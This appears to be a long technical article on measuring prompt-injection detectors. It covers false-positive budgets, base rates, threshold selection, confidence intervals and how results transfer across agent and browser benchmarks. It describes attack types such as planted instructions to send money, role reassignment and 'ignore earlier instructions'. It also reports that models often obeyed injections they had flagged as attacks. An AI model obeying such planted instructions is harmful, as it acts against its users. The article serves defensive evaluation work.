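
| Detector | AUC | At 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
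|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama, 8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa, 184M) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard (Meta's first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1 per cent, PromptShield caught 65.3 per cent of the injections, compared with 9.4 per cent for PromptGuard, the best earlier detector at that rate. The two zeros at 0.05 per cent occur because no threshold below the maximum score gave an FPR that low.

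Both the training data and the model's size contributed to the gain. The DeBERTa version, which is as large as InjecGuard, caught 31.5 per cent of attacks at 0.1 per cent FPR, while InjecGuard caught 6.6 per cent. The larger Llama model caught twice as many as the DeBERTa version. Training the Llama model on 1,000 samples instead of 20,000 lowered its detection rate at 1 per cent FPR to 62 per cent.

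The researchers also trained a version without any chat data and set both versions' thresholds on application data alone. At the threshold for 0.05 per cent FPR, the version without chat training flagged 0.32 per cent of chat requests, compared with 0.06 per cent for the full version. But it also caught more of the injections in application data, 70.9 per cent compared with 53.7 per cent. A company that only protects its own email assistant could reasonably leave out the chat data, but a model provider that screens all its customers' traffic needs it.

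Jacob and colleagues set all these thresholds using the test data, which makes the detection rates somewhat optimistic. They say they should have used separate validation data, though they treated the competing detectors the same way. The benchmark is also in English and contains no tool calls or multi-turn conversations.

### What later tests found

Released detectors have improved a great deal since then. Liu measured detection at 1 per cent FPR on AgentDojo's tool outputs. Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9.5 per cent of the injections, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4 per cent, and Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, caught 82.2 per cent. However, Liu picked each threshold on the same 585 benign outputs used in the test. One per cent of 585 is about six outputs, so the test is too small to measure detection at 0.1 per cent FPR. The test also left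 out PromptShield's detector.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports on probes trained on 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts. Their AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points (hundredths) higher in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplies some samples for training and others for testing, than when they were tested on a dataset left out of training. PromptShield avoids the worst of this problem by testing on separate datasets. Even so, the progress at 1 per cent FPR is much better supported than any claim about 0.1 per cent.

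### Rare attacks and the precision of alarms

Very low FPRs are important because most of what an application reads is harmless. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the FPR. Out of *N* inputs, *Nb* contain an injection and the detector flags *Nbd* of these. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are benign, and it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of them. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels *N* and gives

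precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose the company's email assistant reads 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of which contain an injection, and the detector catches 80 of them. At an FPR of 1 per cent, it also flags 9,999 harmless inputs, so precision is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8 per cent. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, it flags about 1,000 harmless inputs, and precision is 7.4 per cent.

The second figure depends on detection staying at 80 per cent, but a stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate. Applying PromptShield's rates to the same million inputs shows the effect.

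| FPR | Injections caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

At these base rates, better detection barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 100 injections at 1 per cent FPR would still have a precision of 1 per cent. For half of its alarms to be genuine, a detector that caught 80 per cent of the injections could raise at most 80 false alarms in the million, an FPR of 0.008 per cent.

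Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Intrusions are so rare among the events a network records, he argued, that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

The team rarely knows the base rate, and it can change quickly. If an attack campaign raised it to one injection per 1,000 inputs, precision at 80 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent FPR would rise from 7.4 to 44 per cent with no change to the detector. A team should therefore calculate precision for several plausible base rates. Whether a precision of 7 per cent is tolerable depends on how much harm each false alarm does, which is part of deciding whether to deploy.

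### From flagged inputs to blocked tasks

Users notice failed tasks rather than flagged inputs, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of inputs in a task, just as it does with the number of segments in a long document. If the detector wrongly flags each benign input with probability *f* and the errors are independent, all *n* inputs of a task pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The task block rate is therefore

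1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a detector with an FPR of 1 per cent has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, chance of flagging at least one of ten benign inputs. For an agent that reads 50 benign inputs in one task, the chance is 39.5 per cent.

The inputs of one task tend to be similar, as do the segments of one document, so their errors are rarely independent. If the false alarms cluster in a few tasks, they block fewer tasks than the formula predicts. When every input has the same FPR, *f*, the true block rate lies between *f* and *nf*. In the example with ten inputs, the range is 1 to 10 per cent, so the formula's answer is close to the worst case.

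The formula can be checked against Liu's clean replay, which averages about 3.5 benign outputs per task across the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, from the formula | Tasks blocked, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |

The three detectors have almost the same false positive rate (FPR), but ProtectAI v2 blocks 15 percentage points more of the tasks than Prompt Guard 1. Some of the gap between the formula's prediction and the measurement arises because using the average length for tasks of different lengths makes the prediction slightly too high. Variation in task length can't explain the differences between detectors, since all three were tested on the same tasks. A team that has recordings of complete tasks should count the blocked ones directly and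 use the formula only for early estimates.

### Choosing the threshold

The safest procedure sets the threshold without looking at any attacks.

1. **Set an FPR budget.** Suppose the email assistant reads ten inputs per task and the product's owner will accept one lost task in a hundred. Solving 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.01 gives an FPR of about 0.1 per cent.
2. **Choose the threshold on one representative benign sample.** The team scores the texts and sorts them from highest to lowest. With 10,000 texts, a budget of 0.1 per cent allows ten flags, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score.
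3. **Confirm the FPR on another benign sample.** The team freezes the threshold and applies it to fresh texts. If the FPR is too high, the team returns to step 2 and collects new texts for the next confirmation.
4. **Measure detection.** Only now does the team run the injected samples, at the frozen threshold, and report the detection rate together with the FPR from step 3.

Step 3 is necessary because the first sample makes the threshold look better than it is. Sorting *N* benign scores creates *N* + 1 gaps, counting the ones above the highest score and below the lowest, and a new benign text is equally likely to land in any of them. If the team allows *k* flags, *k* + 1 of these gaps lie above the threshold. The expected FPR on new texts is therefore

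(*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1).

With 10,000 texts and ten flags, this is 0.11 per cent, only slightly over budget. With 1,000 texts and one flag, it is 0.2 per cent, twice the budget. A team can correct the average by allowing one fewer flag, but any single threshold may still exceed the budget by chance.

Some teams choose the threshold that gives the best F1 instead. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) did this in *GATE AI*, an evaluation of their own company's detector. They trained the detector five times on different parts of their data and chose a threshold each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 stayed between 98.5 and 98.7 per cent, so it is a poor guide to the threshold. For their headline results they also require an FPR of at most 1 per cent, which is a much firmer constraint. Shire and Kim found that DeBERTa's tuned threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 over five training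 runs. A threshold chosen for one version of a detector may therefore not suit the next, so the team should repeat the procedure after every retraining.

The false-alarm budget can also be a limit on how many completed tasks are lost. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared detectors on AgentDojo by assuming that each detector's false alarms reduced the agent's usefulness by the same 3 per cent. Measuring lost tasks automatically accounts for clustered false alarms, but it requires running the whole agent.

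Useful thresholds may lie very close to the top of the scale. In Jacob and colleagues' test, PromptGuard had an FPR of 2.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.8 per cent at 0.999. The FPR fell to about 1 per cent only when the threshold was raised to 0.99988, which also reduced detection from 22.8 to 12.8 per cent. The team can't find such a threshold if the application's logs round scores to two decimal places.

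### How many samples are enough

A measured rate is only an estimate, because another sample of the same traffic would give a slightly different number. A *95 per cent confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the sampling, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent samples, the Wilson interval works well even when *p* is close to zero:

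(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

In the earlier invented baseline, the detector caught 160 of 200 attacks and flagged 20 of 1,000 benign texts. The interval for its detection rate runs from 74 to 85 per cent, and the interval for its FPR runs from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. A new version that catches 166 of 200 fresh attacks, or 83 per cent, might be no better than the old one.

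If the detector raises no false alarms at all, a shortcut called the *rule of three* gives the highest plausible FPR. The chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent samples is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *f* gives approximately

*f* = 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No false alarms in 3,000 samples therefore means, with 95 per cent confidence, that the FPR is no higher than about 0.1 per cent.

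The 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs in Liu's test. By the rule of three, its FPR there could still be nearly 0.9 per cent. It also flagged none of 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work, where the same rule gives an upper limit of about 0.2 per cent. Neither result shows that it meets an FPR budget of 0.1 per cent.

Three thousand samples are a bare minimum for that budget. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05 per cent, half the budget, would produce no false alarms on 3,000 samples only about 22 per cent of the time. With 10,000 samples, the team can accept up to four false alarms and still have the same 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

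Low FPRs are meaningless on very small benign sets. One of Akinrele and Gowda's test sets has 40 benign samples, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5 per cent. Their figures for "1 per cent FPR" on that set therefore describe detection with no false alarms, and they depend entirely on the highest-scoring benign sample.

All of these calculations assume independent samples, but real mail contains many near-copies. If 3,000 emails come from 300 templates with ten copies each, a detector that passes one copy will probably pass the other nine. A common correction divides the sample size by

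1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of copies in each group and ρ measures how alike the detector's verdicts are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten copies and ρ = 0.9, the divisor is 9.1. The 3,000 emails then carry as much information as about 330 independent ones, and the limit from the rule of three rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

Repeated runs of the same task cause this problem too. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a system that sets traps to reveal a hijacked agent, reports a Wilson interval for a false-positive rate based on 485 runs, made up of five runs of each of 97 AgentDojo tasks. If none of the runs had raised an alarm, the interval's upper limit would be 0.8 per cent if all 485 runs were independent, but 3.8 per cent if the five runs of each task always agreed. The correct limit lies between the two, depending on how much the agent's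 behaviour varies from run to run.

The copies still belong in the representative set, but the team has to account for them when it calculates the interval. Goehausen and Sousa find near-copies by breaking each text into overlapping runs of five characters and grouping texts that share at least about 80 per cent of them. They use the groups to keep copies from appearing in both the training and test data, but the team can also use them to calculate intervals.

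One way to do that is the *bootstrap*. A program draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many groups as the original sample, then calculates the rate. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Liu resampled by task to get intervals for the task block rates, and the interval for PIGuard's rate of 59.8 per cent was 51 to 70 per cent. The bootstrap doesn't work when the sample contains no false alarms, because every redrawn sample has none either and the interval has zero width. In that case the team needs the rule of three, counting groups instead of texts.

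### Scores that match probabilities

A team can check whether scores match real probabilities by sorting samples into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its samples that contain an injection. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of samples in each bin. In Goehausen and Sousa's evaluation, it was 0.0081 before they adjusted the scores and 0.0016 afterwards. This average can be small despite large errors in the middle of the scale if nearly all the samples score close to 0 or 1.

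Akinrele and Gowda cite work by Guo and colleagues, who found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident and that a simple method called *temperature scaling* corrects much of this. Like a probe, many detectors compute their score as σ(*z*), where *z* can be any number. Temperature scaling divides *z* by a constant *T* first:

new score = σ(*z* / *T*).

An engineer chooses the *T* that best fits the scores to a set of labelled samples. If *T* is 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88, and one of 0.88 becomes 0.73. The scores stay in the same order because every *z* is divided by the same positive number.

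Since the order of the scores stays the same, so do the ROC curve, the AUC and the detection rate at any given FPR. But the threshold has to change with the scores. With *T* = 2, a threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Leaving it at 0.95 would be equivalent to raising it to 0.997 on the old scale, and the detector would miss attacks it used to flag.

Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration is largely to blame when detectors with good AUCs fail at low FPRs. They acknowledge that they didn't test this, and poor calibration can't explain their own results if it only distorts the scores without changing their order. They read the detection rate at 1 per cent FPR from each test set's ROC curve, which depends only on that order. Those failures must come from benign samples that score at least as high as the attacks. Poor calibration can do harm when a team sets a threshold on one kind of data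 and applies it to another.

*Isotonic regression*, the method Goehausen and Sousa used, fits a rising staircase to the scores instead of a smooth curve. It never reverses the order of two inputs, but it can give them the same score, and then no threshold can separate them. A team should therefore apply the blocking threshold to the raw scores and use the adjusted scores for display.

To correct scores for a different mix of samples, the team can work with odds, the probability of an injection divided by the probability of none:

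live odds = test odds × (live base-rate odds / test base-rate odds).

Suppose a detector's scores were calibrated on a test set in which one sample in six was an injection, and a live message scores 0.8. The score gives odds of 4 to 1, and the test's base-rate odds are 1 to 5, or 0.2. If one live message in 10,000 is an attack, the live base-rate odds are about 0.0001, and the message's odds of being an attack are 4 × 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.002. The reviewer should therefore see a probability of about 0.2 per cent rather than 80 per cent. This assumes that live attacks and benign messages resemble those in the test and that only their proportions differ.

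### One threshold or several

An overall FPR can hide a much higher rate in one application. Suppose a company uses the same detector and threshold for its email assistant, which produces 90 per cent of the traffic, and for a tool that summarises contracts. The detector flags 0.05 per cent of the emails and 0.55 per cent of the contracts, so the overall rate is 0.1 per cent and the company meets its budget. But a contract task with ten documents would fail about 5 per cent of the time. The company could set a higher threshold for contracts to bring their FPR down to 0.1 per cent, and lower the email threshold a little to catch more attacks.

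Setting a separate threshold for each application is useful when benign texts from two applications score differently but, within each application, attacks still score higher than benign texts. It can't help if the detector gives ordinary contracts the same scores as attacks.

Goehausen and Sousa apply one threshold to all 16 of their benchmarks, because choosing the best threshold for each would inflate the results. That objection applies to thresholds chosen on the test samples. A company knows which application sent each text, so it can fairly set a threshold for each application in advance, provided it confirms the false positive rate on texts it didn't use to set the threshold.

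Setting a separate threshold for each application requires a lot of data. Confirming an FPR of 0.1 per cent takes at least 3,000 independent benign texts per application, and choosing the threshold takes more. For 20 applications, confirmation alone takes at least 60,000 texts, and the company has to repeat the whole procedure each time it retrains the detector. It can reuse the texts if nobody has tuned the detector or the threshold on them. An application that handles 50 documents a week would need more than a year to collect 3,000, so the company may have to give it the same threshold as similar applications and accept a much less certain FPR. The company can start by setting separate thresholds for its busiest applications, where texts accumulate fastest.

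## How results change from one application to another

A company that can't collect thousands of its own samples may rely on a detector's published results, but those come from someone else's emails, records or web pages. In 2025, for example, Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors on email and table tasks from the BIPIA benchmark and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. Liu tested whether such results hold in other settings and found that PIGuard's didn't. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo.

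### Fifteen detectors and two judges on three benchmarks

Liu's three benchmarks differ in content, format and attacks.

- **AgentDojo** simulates office, travel, banking and chat tools, which return their data as YAML. Its attacks are explicit instructions to the agent, and all of them ask for an action, such as sending money.
- **τ-bench** simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with records in JSON. It contains no attacks, so Liu took 62 from another collection, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which outside sellers write in a real marketplace.
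- **BIPIA** puts attacks at the start, middle or end of emails, tables and programming answers. It divides the attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu's main results use only the test half.

Nine of the fifteen detectors are classifiers from 2023 to 2025: three by ProtectAI, three versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, JasperLS, TestSavant and PIGuard. (PIGuard and InjecGuard count as one because they gave the same scores on everything Liu tested.) Five more date from 2025 and 2026: the two Sentinel models, plus Sheltron, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs, which are meant for the text that agents read. The fifteenth, Prismor, is a small generative model trained to classify prompts. The two judges are the general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

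The table gives the share of injections that each one caught at 1 per cent FPR.

| Detector | Year | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 2023 | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 2023 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 2024 | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| TestSavant | 2024 | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
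| PIGuard | 2025 | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 2025 | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2025 | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 2025 | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2025 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 2026 | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
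| Qwen judge | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Liu set a separate threshold for each detector on each benchmark, so unsuitable thresholds can't explain the differences. A company that set a separate threshold for each application would still have found PIGuard nearly useless on AgentDojo.

*Kendall's τ* measures how well two rankings agree. (It has nothing to do with τ-bench.) Take every possible pair of detectors and check whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. If they agree on *C* pairs and disagree on *D*, and there are no ties,

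τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen detectors, BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so τ is 1/105, or about 0.01. A team that used BIPIA to choose the better of two detectors for AgentDojo would be right about half the time, no better than chance. Liu found a τ of 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so these rankings may be weakly related or unrelated.

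Changing the attacks within AgentDojo had much less effect. Liu repeated the test with five other attack templates, and Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender, Prismor and the larger Prompt Guard 2 remained the best four, in the same order. A red team that tries many templates in one test environment may therefore learn little about how a detector will perform in another.

### False alarms transferred better

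False-positive ranks were much more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a τ of 0.67. Excluding ties, AgentDojo and τ-bench agree on 83 of 98 pairs. These results cover eight of the detectors at their default threshold of 0.5, on outputs that contain no attack.

| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
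| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The detectors' ranking carried over from one application to another, but their rates often changed. Prompt Guard 1 blocked more than half of the tasks in AgentDojo and fewer than a tenth of those in τ-bench, while Prismor's false positives rose sevenfold. A team can reasonably use a public agent benchmark to rule out detectors like JasperLS, but not to predict the false-positive rate in its own application.

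A detector that raises no false alarms in one application may still raise them in another. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs but raised a few false alarms on τ-bench. Even for AgentDojo, the rule of three allows a false-positive rate of nearly 0.9 per cent.

One likely reason for the better transfer is that both benchmarks' benign outputs are structured records from simulated databases, while the attacks differ between benchmarks in author and wording. On ordinary prose, by contrast, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2 per cent of business emails and 0.5 per cent of web pages.

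### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's developers have published its training data, so Liu could search it for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and clean text, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. The training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and 31 per cent of its clean emails.

PIGuard's training data contained none of the attacks from the test half of BIPIA, so PIGuard hadn't memorised them. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of text. PIGuard caught 97.9 per cent of the attacks across both halves at a 1 per cent false positive rate, only slightly more than the 95.1 per cent it caught in the test half alone. Training on one half and testing on the other is normal practice, but it measures performance on material similar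 to the training data.

InjecAgent's attacks allowed a more direct test of whether training on an attack helps a detector catch it in a new application. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool output. Liu put all 62 into product names in τ-bench, where PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8 per cent of those containing one of the other nine. Training on the attack text gave PIGuard no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Nine attacks are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a large one looks unlikely.

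Horizon-Labs's developers, by contrast, trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found no attack from any of the three test collections in the five such datasets they used, yet Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that this resemblance matters more than having seen the attacks.

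The evidence that this is a general rule is weaker. Only these two detectors' developers published enough for an audit, and a search for exact text misses paraphrases. Some results also don't fit the rule well. Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2 doesn't mention training on agent data, but the model did reasonably well on both agent benchmarks. Sheltron's developers trained it on such data, but it caught only 20.1 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo.

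The PIGuard comparison still suggests that a detector trained on the red team's attacks as bare sentences may not learn to find them in calendar records. Engineers should train it on the complete records, with the attacks in place, that differential replay already produces.

### Goals that most detectors missed

BIPIA sorts its attacks into five groups, and PIGuard was the only detector or judge that did well on all of them. Attacks in the hardest group to catch tell the model to do an unrelated, harmless task, like writing the poem about tea. PIGuard caught 93 per cent of these attacks, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39 per cent, and every other method caught at most 20 per cent.

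In the remaining groups, different methods missed different attacks. Sheltron caught 87 per cent of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question, for example by making it reverse the text, while the Qwen judge caught 1 per cent. In one of the two code groups, the Qwen judge caught 61 per cent of the attacks and Sheltron caught 16 per cent.

The judge may have done poorly because of its instructions. Liu's question about acting beyond the user's request doesn't clearly cover a change to the answer. Liu tried only one wording, so the experiment can't show whether the poor result came from the judge's ability or from the question.

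If a detector in an email assistant misses a request for a poem, it may do little harm. However, red teams like to use harmless goals in place of dangerous ones, so that nobody gets hurt if the attack works. These results suggest that a detector may treat the two very differently, so testing it with harmless goals could badly underestimate how well it detects dangerous attacks.

### The same content in another format

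Formatting or source labels alone can change a detector's false positive rate (FPR). When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold fell from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, while its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and changing this from "other" to "tool result" cut its FPR on clean τ-bench outputs from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent.

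Such changes are worth trying because they take almost no effort, but they don't fix a detector that is unsuited to the application. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0 per cent of AgentDojo's injections at 1 per cent FPR. Sheltron's more accurate label reduced detection on AgentDojo from 30.3 to 20.1 per cent at the same FPR.

BrowseSafe++ tests the effect of format on a larger scale, using web pages, which browser agents read in several ways. Chen and colleagues provide 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean pages, each as HTML, Markdown (a simpler text format), an *accessibility tree* (an outline of the page's elements) and a screenshot. They checked that the injection was present in all four formats, then gave 16 models the same detection instructions and the three text versions of 18,350 test pages. Each cell gives the F1 score, then the FPR on clean pages.

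| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983; 1.4% | 0.933; 7.4% | 0.930; 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916; 14.3% | 0.913; 15.1% | 0.916; 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893; 21.0% | 0.890; 21.2% | 0.897; 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889; 22.7% | 0.901; 19.2% | 0.907; 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882; 25.3% | 0.895; 21.0% | 0.874; 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865; 4.0% | 0.849; 3.8% | 0.844; 4.8% |

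Even the researchers' own text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, had a false-positive rate about five times as high on Markdown as on HTML, although it was trained on pages from the same collection.

GPT-6 Astra led the general-purpose models in all three formats, but the order below it changed. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML and behind it on the other two. Screenshots caused larger changes. The small model GPT-5.4 nano had a best F1 of 0.784 on text but 0.375 on screenshots.

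Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower F1 than Astra but raised far fewer false alarms. On HTML, Astra caught about 97 per cent of the injections and Opus 5.5 about 80 per cent, judging from the published figures. Astra's F1 is higher because half of the test pages contain an attack. If only ten of 10,000 pages contained one, Astra would catch about ten and raise some 1,430 false alarms, while Opus 5.5 would catch eight and raise about 400. Both models had to answer yes or no, so a team can't reduce the false alarms by raising a threshold.

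Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge between 25 and 30 per cent of the pages, which complicates the comparison. On HTML, its FPR is 6.5 per cent if refusals are left out and 23.6 per cent if they count as flags. Which figure to use depends on what the application would do with a page that the model refused to judge.

The format also affects which attacks get through. Chen and colleagues report that detection in Markdown was 14 to 16 points lower for some attacks, such as those that give the model a new role, but only 4 points lower for those that tell it to ignore earlier instructions. The open model GPT-OSS caught 73.7 per cent of attacks in its best single format and 87.7 per cent when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection. However, scanning a clean page in all three formats also creates three chances of a false alarm.

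### Languages, rare sites and new attacks

In about a quarter of the BrowseSafe++ pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page isn't. Translating each attack to match its page would remove this pattern from a test set.

The F1 scores in the table combine all languages and types of site, so they mostly reflect the few that are most common in the test set. Of the 9,175 attacked test pages, 8,350 have an injection in English and 123 have one in Russian. Missing every Russian injection would lower a detector's overall detection rate by little more than one percentage point. The test set has 2,903 attacked pages from news sites and blogs but only 46 from online checkouts, where an injection could do the most direct financial harm. Those 46 pages are too few to give a precise detection rate for checkouts.

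Results for a single application can also become outdated. Chen and colleagues dated the real injections and sorted them by attack type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Over roughly the same period, attacks that assign the model a new role grew from 21 to 35 per cent of the distinct injections. Old samples remain useful for regression tests, but a team also needs recent ones to measure how well the detector works now.

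A model that detects injections well may still follow them when it works as an agent. The researchers gave 15 of the models a task to carry out on each attacked page and compared their behaviour with their earlier verdicts. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74 per cent of those the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8 per cent of pages, compared with 1.6 per cent for Astra. A team that uses one model for both jobs has to test each job separately.

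### When the best detector changes with the test

Liu compared finished products trained on different data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the test. Akinrele and Gowda trained most of their detectors on the same 694 prompts and tested them in four settings. These detectors included simple word-counting models, the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and combinations of these with hand-written rules for signs such as an attempt to override instructions. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses ProtectAI v2. Their main measure was *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts.

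| Test setting | Highest macro-F1 | Highest detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources | RoBERTa, with or without rules (0.95) | DeBERTa (74%) |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa (0.75) | RoBERTa with rules (46%) |
| Injections and harmless texts with trigger words | Word counting (0.81) | DeBERTa (35%) |
| A standard injection benchmark, Qualifire | Sentence-meaning model with rules (0.73) | LLM Guard (above 11.8%) |

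The detector with the highest macro-F1 was different in each of the four settings, and none of those detectors was also best at 1 per cent FPR. LLM Guard came close to the highest macro-F1 on Qualifire, but it caught nothing at 1 per cent FPR when the harmless texts contained trigger words.

Some of the gaps, such as DeBERTa's 0.003 lead in macro-F1 on harmful requests, are small enough to be chance, since the researchers trained each model only three times. Harmful requests also aren't prompt injections, so that row is more relevant to content filters. LLM Guard's sharp drop in performance is harder to dismiss, and it fits the pattern in PIDS-Bench, where errors on code and legal text went in opposite directions.

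### Leaving out a whole source

A team can estimate the effect of a new application by leaving one source of data out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this with its probes through *leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation, which leaves out each dataset in turn.

A probe trained on benign emails from the former energy company Enron flagged 0.8 per cent of other benign Enron emails, while one trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4 per cent. The two tests used different samples, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Across the six datasets that allowed this comparison, accuracy was between 1 and 25 percentage points lower when the probe had not trained on that dataset.

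The results also depended on which model supplied the hidden states. When training excluded InjecAgent, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 per cent of the InjecAgent attacks, while one on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Part of the explanation may be that datasets are easy to recognise. Another classifier identified a prompt's source with 96.6 per cent accuracy, and 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign text, so in those cases knowing the source is enough to know the label. The evidence isn't conclusive, because removing 14 features that seemed to work this way hardly changed the results. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some samples more weight, didn't close the gap either.

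Judges need no training on these datasets, but their results similarly vary with their instructions. The same Llama model caught between 11 and 93 per cent of indirect injections, depending on which of four versions of the question it was given. The version that caught 93 per cent also flagged 91 per cent of BIPIA's harmless emails.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports an extreme case from an open-source toolkit. A detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style had an F1 of 1.000 on artificial test data, but an F1 of zero on 50 new business documents because it caught none of the 30 that contained injections. The new set is small and a language model helped to write it, but the result shows that a detector can score perfectly on data similar to what its developer had in mind and still fail on other data.

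A company with several applications can run the same check by training the detector on all but one and testing it on the one left out. This estimates how well the detector would work on a new product without retraining. The estimate will be too optimistic if the applications share templates or if the same people wrote the attacks for all of them.

### A results table for several domains

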